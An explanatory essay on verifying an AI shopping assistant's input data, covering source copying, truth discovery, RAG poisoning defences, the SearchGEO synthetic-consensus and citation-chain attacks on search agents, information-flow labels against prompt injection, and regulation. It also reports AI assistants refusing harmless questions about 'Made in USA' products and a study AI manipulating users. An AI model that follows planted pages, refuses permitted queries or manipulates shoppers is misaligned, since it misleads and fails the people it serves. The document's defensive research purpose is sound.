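Suppose an assistant checks whether the fryer deserves more than 4.5 stars by consulting three independent sources, each with an 80% chance of being right, and taking the majority answer. All three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such sources, it would be right 94.2% of the time.

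If the three sources are copies of one another, they are all right or all wrong, so the majority is right only 80% of the time. Two copies and one independent source do no better, because the copies always outvote the third. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If three independent sources are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

Most sources fall somewhere between full independence and copying. When their errors follow a bell curve with the same spread, and every pair has correlation ρ, k sources are worth

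k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones, a standard result that Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, use as a starting point. With a correlation of 0.5, three sites are worth 1.5 independent sites and ten are worth 1.8. No number of sites would be worth more than two. The same problem arises when a developer asks several AI agents instead of several websites. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents with the same underlying model, document collection or tool may provide much less independent information than three separate messages suggest.

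Copying is common enough in news to matter for cross-checking. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English articles. The real share is higher, because the sample left out most of the articles that could have matched. Most of the classified copies were news agency stories, articles shared between newspapers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces.

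In one experiment, four models read false claims about invented people, so they had little evidence beyond the reports themselves, much like an assistant reading a rating. Three identical reports from different invented outlets persuaded the two smaller models far more often than one report did.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
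| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Llama seems to have counted outlets, because it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that consistently heeded the note. But knowing that three reports are copies of one doesn't show whether the claim is true. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the note also made Gemini reject true reports.

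A pipeline can instead remove the copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real articles and showed the models one report from each group of copies. The share of copied lies that phi4 accepted fell from about 60% to 9%, and Llama's fell from a similar level to 7%. The filter also reduced the share of true claims they accepted, by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 for Llama.

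Reworded copies are harder to detect. When three language models each rewrote 200 articles, the text comparison linked none of the rewrites to their originals. Checking whether a report names any new people, places or organisations caught most of these rewrites, but it recognised only 17% of the reports that human writers had based on the same source in their normal work. Detecting sources that agree on a lie without copying each other remains an unsolved problem.

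A developer could also tell the model to count each source once, but this can discard evidence. Shao and colleagues tested such an instruction on puzzles with an exact answer. Two sources each issued three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report was right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, and one if they are copies. At two levels of dependence in between, they are worth 1.7 and 1.3 independent reports.

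Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction whenever the errors were unrelated, and their answers got worse because they ignored four of the six reports. GPT-6 Luna mostly failed to follow it, yet its answers improved. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction hurt when the errors were unrelated and helped when the reports were copies. A pipeline therefore needs to estimate how much its sources depend on each other before it discounts them.

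### Estimating accuracy and copying from the data

An assistant rarely knows in advance which websites are accurate or which copy from others. Truth discovery methods estimate both from the values the sites publish. In *Data Fusion*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) explain one such method, which they first published in 2009.

In one published example, five websites list the employers of five researchers. One site is right about everyone. Two others copy from a third, which is wrong about three researchers, so a simple vote gives the wrong employer for those three. A better vote would give more weight to accurate sites and less to copiers. But this method needs the true values to measure each site's accuracy, and it needs those accuracy measurements to find the true values.

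To solve this, Dong and colleagues' software starts by assuming that all sites are equally accurate. It then estimates which sites copy, uses that to estimate which values are true, and updates each site's accuracy. It repeats these steps until the accuracy figures settle.

Each vote's weight depends on the site's accuracy. If a site is right with probability A and there are n possible false values, its vote multiplies the odds of the value it gives by

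nA / (1 − A)

With five possible false values, a vote from a site with 97% accuracy has a weight of 162, compared with 7.5 at 60% accuracy and 3.3 at 40%. If three sites with these accuracies give three different answers, the most accurate site's answer is correct with probability 162 / (162 + 7.5 + 3.3 + 3), or 92%. The last 3 stands for the three possible values that no site gave.

The software detects copying mainly by looking for shared mistakes. Two accurate sites will often give the same correct value, but they are unlikely to make the same error independently when many errors are possible. Suppose two sites are each right 80% of the time, there are 100 possible false values, and a copier copies 80% of its data. Both sites would give the true value 64% of the time if they were independent and 77% if one copied the other, so a shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by only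 1.2. They would give the same false value 0.04% of the time if they were independent and 16% if one copied the other, so a single shared error multiplies the odds by 400.

*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) points out that a site may be copying some of its data if it is much more or less accurate on the items it shares with another site than on the rest. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes methods that also use update history to detect copying. It adds that several sites may copy from the same original, or one may copy through another, which is harder to untangle than direct copying.

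Dong and colleagues tested their method on 877 online bookstores that listed authors for 1,263 books. They checked the results for 100 of the books against the covers.

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| Vote weighted by accuracy | 79% |
| Vote adjusted for copying | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, also allowing for similar author lists | 89% |

Adjusting for copying helped more than weighting sources by accuracy did. Being large and widely copied was also a poor sign of quality. A vote among the ten bookstores that others copied most was right only 58% of the time.

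The method works less well for ratings than for authors. A book has one correct list of authors, but a fryer can correctly be rated 4.1 stars at one shop and 4.3 at another because different people bought it there. Copying may be easier to spot in review counts, though. Shops that collect their own reviews will rarely have the same count, so two that both list exactly 9,800 are probably using the same feed, even if that number is correct.

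### Answering from each passage separately

Truth discovery needs many values from every source, which a shopping assistant may not have. Other methods use the search results for a single question. They address a weakness that Zhan and colleagues measured, which is that a single false passage can mislead a model.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a defence called RobustRAG. An ordinary retrieval pipeline puts all the passages into one prompt, where a malicious passage can influence how the model reads the others. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a vote. For short written answers, it can count keywords across the answers, keep the common ones and ask the model to answer from those alone. A second version combines the next-word probabilities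 that the model produces from each passage.

An attacker who controls k′ passages can add at most k′ votes to a wrong answer, so if the right answer leads by more than k′ votes among the honest passages, it wins whatever the attacker writes. For example, if honest passages favour the right answer by five votes to three, one malicious passage can't change the result, but two could force a tie. The useful honest passages must outnumber the malicious ones. Otherwise, Xiang and colleagues argue, even a person relying on the passages couldn't find the right answer.

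When one of ten passages was malicious, RobustRAG guaranteed correct answers to about 70% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. It could guarantee none when five of the ten were malicious. In tests with actual attacks, at most 15% succeeded, compared with 37% to 100% without the defence. The system took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer.

Several later defences try to discard less of the useful information. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) again has the model answer from each passage separately, and a second model marks which answers contradict each other. The software keeps the largest set of passages with no contradictions and uses search rank to break ties. This removes every malicious passage if contradiction detection is perfect and fewer than half of the passages are malicious. With a limited rate of detection errors, the paper's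 proof covers attacks on up to a fifth of the passages, and the defence is more likely to succeed as the number of passages rises.

On questions about recent news, GPT-4o-mini with this defence was right 76% of the time without an attack and 70% when the top-ranked passage contained malicious instructions. With RobustRAG it was right 71% and 68% of the time, and with no defence 77% and 49%. Search rank may be a worse guide for shopping, though, because a false review count could raise a product's rank in a catalogue like Shopify's.

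*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms small groups of passages and looks for the meaning that more than half of the groups share. With 20% of the passages poisoned, the system answered 71% of questions correctly on one dataset, and only 1% of attacks succeeded. The method's guarantee requires most groups to be free of poisoned passages, which is stricter than requiring most passages to be clean. For example, ten passages form 45 pairs. With two poisoned passages, 28 pairs are clean, but with three, only 21 are, and the guarantee fails.

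In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure how each passage changes the internal activations of a separate model and drop the passages whose effects differ most from the majority. They compare this method with earlier defences on three sets of questions, with one poisoned passage in ten. The averages for Llama-3.1-8B under one attack show a tradeoff.

| Defence | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
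|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 53% | 40% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 71% | 12% |
| TrustRAG | 80% | 79% | 12% |
| RAGSentinel | 68% | 66% | 5% |

RAGSentinel stopped the most attacks but lowered accuracy by about 12 points when there was no attack. TrustRAG kept its accuracy partly by using information the model had learned in training, which wouldn't help with a star rating. RAGSentinel also became less effective as the share of poisoned passages approached half. When four or more in ten passages were poisoned, wrong answers chosen by the attacker outnumbered correct ones.

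All four guarantees or results depend on most of the evidence being genuine, which agreement alone can't establish. By contrast, *GuardRAG* (2026) treats tight clusters of similar passages as a possible sign of an attack. However, genuine passages about the same fact can also look coordinated, so the filter may remove them.

These defences also count each passage separately, even when several share an origin. If seven shops display reviews from one manufacturer's feed and three collect their own, the manufacturer's version wins the vote seven to three, and RobustRAG would reliably protect it even if it is wrong. A pipeline should group passages by origin, where it can identify the origin, before counting them.

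### Pages that only look independent

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren et al., 2026) tests whether search agents notice that apparently separate pages have a common origin. In the test, called SearchGEO, 13 models were given 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. A program inserted false pages into otherwise real search results, and an attack counted as successful if the agent recommended the product or service that the pages promoted.

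Overall, attack success ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The kind of attack mattered a great deal.

| Attack | What the agent finds | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | One page with a concealed command | 0.3% |
| Forged authority | One page from an invented institution | 14.2% |
| Synthetic consensus | Three kinds of page that agree without citing each other | 24.8% |
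| Citation chain | An invented authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

The chain was on average the most successful attack, even though an agent that followed its citations would find that all three pages lead back to one claim. The visible links between the pages didn't prevent the attack from succeeding, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the citations because the chain also includes a forged authority.

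Chen and colleagues varied the number of false pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. In the synthetic consensus attack, success rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same institutional source made almost no difference, but the model treated pages that looked like an institution, a news site and a forum as independent sources, even though the attacker controlled all three.

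Not all of the safest models owed their results to better cross-checking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining results. GPT-5.4-mini, with an attack success rate of 0.8%, searched less and seems to have relied on prior knowledge. In a further test, three false pages promoted invented add-on skills for AI agents. GPT-5.4-mini, which probably had much less prior knowledge of this subject, accepted 17 of 18. Claude accepted none, but when there was no attack, it wrongly denied in eight of ten cases that OpenClaw, a real agent system, or its skills were a legitimate option. Checking a star rating is more like the test with invented skills than the main test, because the model has little prior knowledge of the rating.

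Results from one such test may not carry over to another. Gemini 3 Flash was the most vulnerable model in Chen and colleagues' test but the least vulnerable in Luo and Chen's test of invented brands. Luo and Chen edited existing pages, while Chen and colleagues wrote new ones designed to support each other. A developer who chose the model because of Luo and Chen's result would have been unprepared for a synthetic consensus.

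Prompting agents to examine sources and cross-validate claims helped somewhat, lowering attack success from 31% to 25% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20% to 13% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 17% to 6% for MiniMax-M2.7. Chen and colleagues conclude that software around the model should track where evidence came from and check whether sources are independent, with prompts as a supplement.

### The same fryer at another shop

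To cross-check the air fryer's rating, an assistant must first find the same fryer elsewhere. A barcode number is enough to identify it if both shops publish the number correctly. Without one, software has to compare titles, photos and specifications, and might confuse the five-litre model with a larger one or this year's version with last year's. One factory may also sell the same fryer under several brand names. Books are easier to match because each edition normally has its own ISBN.

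Matching errors can produce more warnings than inflated ratings do. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 products have inflated ratings, that the software matches 10% of products to the wrong model, and that half of those mismatches produce a rating difference large enough to trigger a warning. The cross-check would wrongly flag 49 of the 980 products without inflated ratings. Even if it also caught all 20 inflated ratings, 49 of its 69 warnings, or more than two-thirds, would be false.

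Even when records are matched correctly, we still have to decide how large a difference is suspicious. Part of any difference is due to chance. The standard error measures how much an average typically varies by chance, and equals the standard deviation of the individual ratings divided by the square root of their number. In the star breakdown for the fryer's 310 genuine reviews, the standard deviation is about 1.4.

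Suppose another shop gives the fryer 4.2 stars from 60 reviews of its own. The standard error is 1.4 / √60, or about 0.18, so the feed's 4.9 is almost four standard errors higher, which chance is very unlikely to explain. With only ten reviews at the other shop, the standard error would be 0.44, and chance could explain the same difference.

The two shops' customers may also differ, or one site may attract more complaints. A pipeline can allow for this by comparing the two sites' ratings across many products. If ratings at the second shop usually run 0.3 stars lower, the unexplained difference for the fryer falls from 0.7 to 0.4 stars, or about two standard errors. A difference of that size would justify checking the rating further, but it isn't enough to accuse anyone of manipulating it.

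Before comparing the averages, the pipeline should check whether the shops share reviews. Manufacturers and review companies often syndicate the same reviews to several retailers' sites. Identical texts, dates or star breakdowns would reveal this. If the reviews are shared, the second shop's rating adds no evidence about the fryer, though it may still show that an aggregator changed the number.

Some figures have no independent second source. Only the marketplace can count the reviews posted on its site, and every other site that gives this number got it from the marketplace. Comparing the feed with the marketplace's own page can reveal that someone entered a different number in the feed, but to learn anything more, an assistant needs evidence about the product other than its rating or review count.

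### Test purchases and complaints

A consumer organisation or the assistant's developer could buy the fryer and test it. The result wouldn't depend on the seller's reviews, and if the tester buys anonymously from ordinary stock, the seller can't send a specially chosen unit. One purchase can show that a "five-litre" fryer holds three litres, or that the shop doesn't deliver.

A tester learns much less about reliability from a single purchase. If one fryer in 20 is faulty, a tester who buys one will miss the problem 95% of the time. A 95% chance of finding at least one faulty fryer would require buying 59, which is too expensive for most products. The first of Schlichtkrull's five steps applies here too, and a developer could save test purchases for products that sell in large numbers or have records that already look odd.

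Complaints come from people who have used the product over time, and recall notices from safety regulators are often public. But an absence of complaints means little for a new fryer, and a competitor could submit false complaints. Forty complaints would be alarming for a fryer with 500 sales but not for one with 200,000, and outsiders rarely know how many a shop has sold.

A marketplace has that information, and it also records how many buyers returned the fryer. Return rates are harder to manipulate than star ratings. If 1,000 genuine buyers return 150 fryers, the rate is 15%. The 248 staged purchases that would raise the rating from 4.1 to 4.5 stars would lower the return rate only to 12%, assuming the fake reviewers keep their fryers. Lowering it to 5% would take 2,000 staged purchases. At a 15% marketplace fee, the seller would pay about $27,000 in fees, plus the cost of the fryers.

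## Deciding what to do with an unverified record

A pipeline may run all its checks on the air fryer and still not establish whether the 4.9 rating is true. A record can pass a check, fail it, or be impossible to test, for example because no other shop sells the fryer. A record that passes is less likely to be false than one the check couldn't test. Suppose 5% of records are false, and a check catches 70% of those and never flags a true one. A record that passes then has a 1.6% chance of being false, while an untested record still has a 5% chance.

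Either way, the pipeline has to do something with the rating.

| Option | What happens to the air fryer | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Use the value | The model sees 4.9 stars from 9,800 reviews | The checks passed, or a mistake would cost little |
| Lower its weight | The ranking counts 9,800 reviews as 40 | Nothing confirms or contradicts the rating |
| Rank without it | The model compares price, size and features only | A check failed |
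| Tell the user | The assistant says it couldn't confirm the rating | The user can act on the warning |
| Ask first | The order waits for the shopper's approval | The purchase is hard to undo |
| Stop | The assistant doesn't order the fryer | The record is probably false and the loss would be large |

Lowering the weight of an unverified record works only if competing products have better evidence. The Bayesian average used earlier adds 50 reviews at 4.3 stars to each product. Capping the fryer's review count at 40 lowers its score from 4.90 to 4.57, just below the honest competitor's 4.58. But if nobody has verified the competitor's 120 reviews either, the same cap lowers its score to 4.48, and the fryer ranks higher again.

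Removing an unverified rating before ranking takes away any advantage a seller gained by inflating it, but the blank field can hurt honest sellers. A search filter that requires 4.5 stars would drop them, and a model might treat the blank as a bad sign. The pipeline can avoid this by leaving out the ratings of every seller in the comparison.

Code should remove a rejected value before the model reads the record. In the stock advice experiment by Wu and colleagues, agents noticed the tampering and still recommended unsuitable stocks, so a warning beside the false number may not help much.

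### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a value is false, d the chance that a check catches it if it is, L the loss from acting on it, and c the cost of the check. Without the check, the expected loss is p·L. With it, the expected loss is p·(1 − d)·L, plus c. The check is therefore worth running when

p·d·L > c

Suppose a shopper pays $89.99 for a fryer that is worth about $30 to them, so the loss L is about $60. If the probability p that the record is wrong is 0.05, and the probability d that a check catches the error is 0.7, the expected loss is $3.00 without the check and $0.90 with it. The check is therefore worth running if it costs less than $2.10, including the value of the shopper's time, since rechecking can double the wait.

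A $150 test purchase is far too expensive for one shopper, but everyone considering the same fryer can use the result. If the test catches 70% of false records, it recovers its cost once 72 shoppers would otherwise have bought the fryer.

The rule leaves out false alarms. If the check wrongly rejects 10% of true records, and each mistake costs the shopper $10 by leaving them with a worse fryer, false alarms cost $0.95 per record on average. The check is then worth only $1.15.

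A second check is usually worth less than the first. Ignoring false alarms, a record that has passed one check has a 1.6% chance of being false, so another check with d = 0.7 is worth about $0.65 if it can catch errors the first one missed. If it reads the same feed again, d may be close to zero. A check may also be worth almost nothing if its result doesn't change what the assistant buys.

### Why the chance of a false record is hard to know

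Nobody can count the fakes that go unnoticed, so p, the share of records that are fake, has to be estimated from imperfect tests. The classifier by He and colleagues caught 83% of products with purchased reviews and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. If it flags 15.6% of a shop's products, the implied p is 5%. But if its false alarm rate in that shop is really 14%, p is only about 2.3%. This difference of two percentage points in the false alarm rate more than halves both the estimate and the amount worth spending on checks.

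Sellers also respond to the rule. With p = 0.05, d = 0.7 and c = $1, a pipeline checks only records that could cause a loss above about $29. A seller who works this out can inflate the ratings of cheaper products, which raises p among the records the pipeline doesn't check. Sellers can also lower d by choosing figures that pass the tests.

Checking some records at random makes this harder. Suppose a seller gains $1,000 from an inflated rating that goes unnoticed and loses $9,000 if caught, and the pipeline checks a share q of records. Cheating pays on average only if

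(1 − qd) × $1,000 > qd × $9,000

Cheating is profitable when qd is below 0.1. With d = 0.7, checking about one record in seven is enough to make it unprofitable, but only if someone can impose the $9,000 loss. A marketplace can remove a seller, while a shopping assistant can only stop recommending the fryer to its own users. If the seller loses only the sales it was trying to gain, it still has a reason to inflate the rating.

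### Labels that travel with a value

Marking a rating as unverified is useful only if the mark lasts until the order is placed. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries it through every later step. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that does this for agents.

FIDES gives data an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and can label each field of a JSON record separately. Anything derived from a mix of the two counts as untrusted. If the air fryer's rating is untrusted and the model reads it, everything the model writes afterwards is untrusted. If the model then generates a call to place an order, ordinary code checks the label, which the model can't change however convincing the listing is, and blocks the call.

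Blocking everything that follows an untrusted value would stop a lot of useful work, so FIDES can hide such values from the main model. It replaces each one with a variable name, which the model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. If the main model needs information from the hidden data, a second model with no tools reads it and can return a restricted answer, such as yes or no.

Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with prompt injections. Against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded, but none did with labels and policy checks. These defenses sharply reduced task completion in some areas. In banking, when there was no attack, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 37.5% with policy checks added and 52.5% for FIDES.

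These results concern hidden commands, and the protection is much weaker against false data. A policy may let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text because such an answer can't contain an instruction to send money. But if the question is whether a fryer has more than 4.5 stars, a false "yes" can still lead the agent to buy it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that manipulated text can still make the second model give wrong results.

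Labels also fail when a trusted source is wrong. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) considers a lawful publisher who makes a false claim through the proper channel, so the recorded origin is correct and the label is clean. It quotes the designers of a similar defence, AuthGraph, who admit that their check passes if an attacker poisons the data behind an authorised tool. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which studies false entries in agents' memories, notes that its own labels record the channel a memory arrived through, so an untrusted memory may be accurate and an internal one wrong.

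Much therefore depends on who assigns the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. The developer of a shopping assistant has no list of attacks to work from, and may well label everything from a large marketplace as trusted.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which irrelevant manipulation of untrusted data must not affect an agent's decision. This would prevent a listing from influencing the choice of a fryer by flattering the model, but not by giving a false rating, because ratings are relevant to that choice.

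*Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (2026) argues that no single certificate can cover every kind of trust. A better label for a data feed would therefore record which checks a value has passed. A pipeline could keep separate marks for "signed by the marketplace" and "confirmed by an independent source". If an assistant is shopping for a fryer, code could then block a non-refundable order unless the fryer's rating has the second mark, but still let the assistant add the fryer to a cart.

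*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels can get lost when a model paraphrases and combines its inputs. A strict rule requiring independent confirmation would also hold up nearly every purchase, because most star ratings have none. Limiting the rule to orders that are expensive and hard to reverse seems a reasonable compromise.

### Asking the shopper

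When code blocks an order, the system usually asks the user what to do. Labels can reduce how often it has to ask. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted the approvals that agents needed on the AgentDojo tasks they completed. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average across the test set. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8.

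Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, has the policies in advance and plans around them. It completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 24.3% for the agent that always asked. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data once, after which the system treats it as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of each of the ten actions.

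Asking users fewer questions should reduce confirmation fatigue, where people approve requests without reading them. But the study assumed that users would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones. A shopper who sees only the fryer's record has no more information than the model, and approving the record would make the system trust a false rating.

In *The Illusion of Choice*, presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, Choi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested how well people cope with manipulated retrieval. They used artificial decisions with known right answers. Some people and AI agents relied on a neutral retrieval system, while others relied on one with poisoned sources and hidden instructions to present the evidence misleadingly.

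| Measure | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in decision accuracy | 50 points | 28 points |
| Corrected their decision after new evidence | 40% | 93% |
| Saw manipulation where there was none | 30% | 48% |

Even after the researchers disclosed the manipulation, only 60% of the people affected recognised it, so shoppers are a poor final safeguard. The 50-point fall is probably larger than a false feed alone could cause, though, because a seller can't normally rewrite an assistant's instructions.

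The agents' high correction rate fits Tao and Yin's finding that an agent readily drops a false number once it receives the true one. Their false alarms are a more serious problem. If the rates in *The Illusion of Choice* applied to 1,000 records, 950 of them true, agents would wrongly suspect 456 of the true records and people would wrongly suspect 285. So an agent's suspicion alone shouldn't stop an order, and money is better spent on finding independent evidence.

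Warnings can also make users trust an AI less. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people used an AI system that tried to manipulate them. Disclosing the manipulation as it happened reduced the change in their beliefs, but it also lowered their average rating of the AI's good intentions from 5.02 to 3.51. That AI deserved the loss of trust because it was manipulating them, but a developer might still worry that shoppers would blame an assistant for warning them about somebody else's data.

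If an assistant does ask the shopper, it should provide new information. Asking "Do you want to buy this 4.9-star fryer?" only repeats the false claim. Instead, the assistant should explain that it couldn't confirm the rating, that another shop's customers gave the fryer 4.2 stars, and that a similar fryer costs about the same, then ask whether the shopper still wants to buy it. Code, rather than the model, should decide when to ask, since the models in the No Hacks shopping test never asked the shopper about the deals they doubted.

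### Who should run the checks

The marketplace has the best evidence and the power to remove a listing, but it doesn't bear most of the loss. Suppose it earns a $13.50 fee on the fryer and one misled buyer in ten gets a refund. It loses an average of $1.35 per misled buyer, so the check that is worth $2.10 to the shopper is worth less than five cents to the marketplace. Damage to its reputation would raise that figure, but perhaps not by much if buyers blame the seller.

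A Columbia Law School study suggests that even checks that take very little effort may go unused. In *Made in America, Hidden by AI*, Meyer and Harris (2026) examined Amazon's and Walmart's AI shopping assistants, Alexa for Shopping and Sparky. They looked for products whose listings said "Made in USA" but listed the origin as another country or "imported". Both assistants could spot the contradiction when asked, but the retailers did not flag such listings.

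This is the simplest kind of plausibility check because it compares two fields of one record. A mismatch shows that at least one field is wrong, but not which one or whether anybody lied. In *Walmart and Amazon’s AI Chatbots Can Spot ‘Made in USA’ Fraud*, Adams (2026) concludes that such listings appear to be common, reporting that the researchers found dozens and stopped only because they ran out of time. Adams writes for a group that promotes American manufacturing. The count also can't be used to estimate p without the number of listings searched.

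Meyer and Harris also found that Alexa declined to answer questions about products "Made in USA" but answered the same questions about products "Made in China". PPC Land reports that a Wall Street Journal team reproduced the refusal and that asking for products "in the USA" produced a list.

The evidence about the companies' motives is weaker because much of it comes from the chatbots, which can generate plausible explanations without any information about what managers decided. Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters that Sparky generated a response calling Walmart's inaction "a business calculation, not a legal justification". Its response to the Journal instead described its earlier refusals as "overly cautious". Amazon denies that it intentionally withholds information about where products come from.

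Still, retailers face commercial pressure not to make their assistants more discouraging. According to PPC Land, the head of Walmart's American business has said that Sparky's users spend about 35% more per order than other shoppers, though big spenders may simply be more likely to use Sparky.

An independent agent developer may have better incentives, particularly if users pay for the assistant and can switch to another, but a developer who earns a commission on each sale has much the same incentives as the marketplace. The FTC has begun to address hidden motives of this kind. *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, by DiResta, describes a statement the agency proposed in July 2026, under which AI companies may break the law if they distort a system's outputs to achieve undisclosed objectives. This might cover suppressing a warning to protect sales, but probably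 not repeating a false rating in good faith.

Regulators can require outside audits of both the marketplace and the developer. A proposed FTC order against Amway, a direct-selling company, would have an independent auditor regularly examine its sales records, according to Mondaq's *FTC Updates (September 14–25, 2026)* (2026). A similar audit of a marketplace could compare reviews with real purchases. An auditor of shopping agents should also examine what the agents read. Usman (2026), in *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults*, points out that safety tests almost always examine the model or the user's prompt and ignore the system that selects and orders the information the model receives.

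Auditors without legal powers depend on the marketplace for access. Since March 2026 Amazon has required AI agents to identify themselves, and PPC Land reports that a court has barred Perplexity's Comet agents from password-protected Amazon accounts. Amazon says the identification requirement protects its marketplace, but it could also make independent checks less reliable, since a site that recognises an auditor's software can show it different pages.

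Regulators can give the marketplace more reason to check records by making it bear more of the loss. With p = 0.05 and d = 0.7, a 50-cent check becomes worthwhile once each misled buyer costs the marketplace about $14. In July 2025 the FTC wrote to Amazon and Walmart about third-party sellers whose claims of American origin might be deceptive. In March 2026 a White House executive order, *Ensuring Truthful Advertising of Products Claiming to Be Made in America*, directed the FTC to consider rules under which a marketplace could break the law by having no procedures for verifying such claims.

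Enforcement has been slow. Baratta (2026) counts three lawsuits under the current administration, all against small companies, and some warning letters. Meyer and Harris want Congress to let consumers sue platforms directly. Two senators asked the FTC to investigate the shopping assistants, and Rothauser (2026) reports in *Sens. Await FTC Reply On Amazon, Walmart Shopping Bots* that they were still waiting for a substantive reply in late September. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Public Comment On Whether To Update Rule On Impersonation* reports that the agency has recognised the underlying problem in advertising, where it worries that platforms "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk" of scams.

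Each party's job should depend on what it can see and do. Marketplaces should check reviews against purchases and returns, because nobody else can. Developers should test incoming records, keep the labels and control the final order. Auditors should sample the results of both. Regulators should guarantee auditors' access and penalise marketplaces that don't check.

### The air fryer's record from feed to order

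Suppose a developer's pipeline has a copy of last week's feed and can find the same fryer at a second shop.

| Check | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Field types and ranges | Passed |
| Star breakdown | Found nothing |
| Comparison with similar products | Passed |
| Growth since last week | Failed |
| Marketplace's signature on the record | Found nothing |
| Marketplace's own product page | Passed |
| Rating at the second shop | Failed |

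The pipeline marks the rating and review count as unverified and removes them before the model compares the fryers. If the shopper still wants this fryer, code holds the order, shows the shopper the second shop's 4.2-star rating, and then asks whether to buy it.
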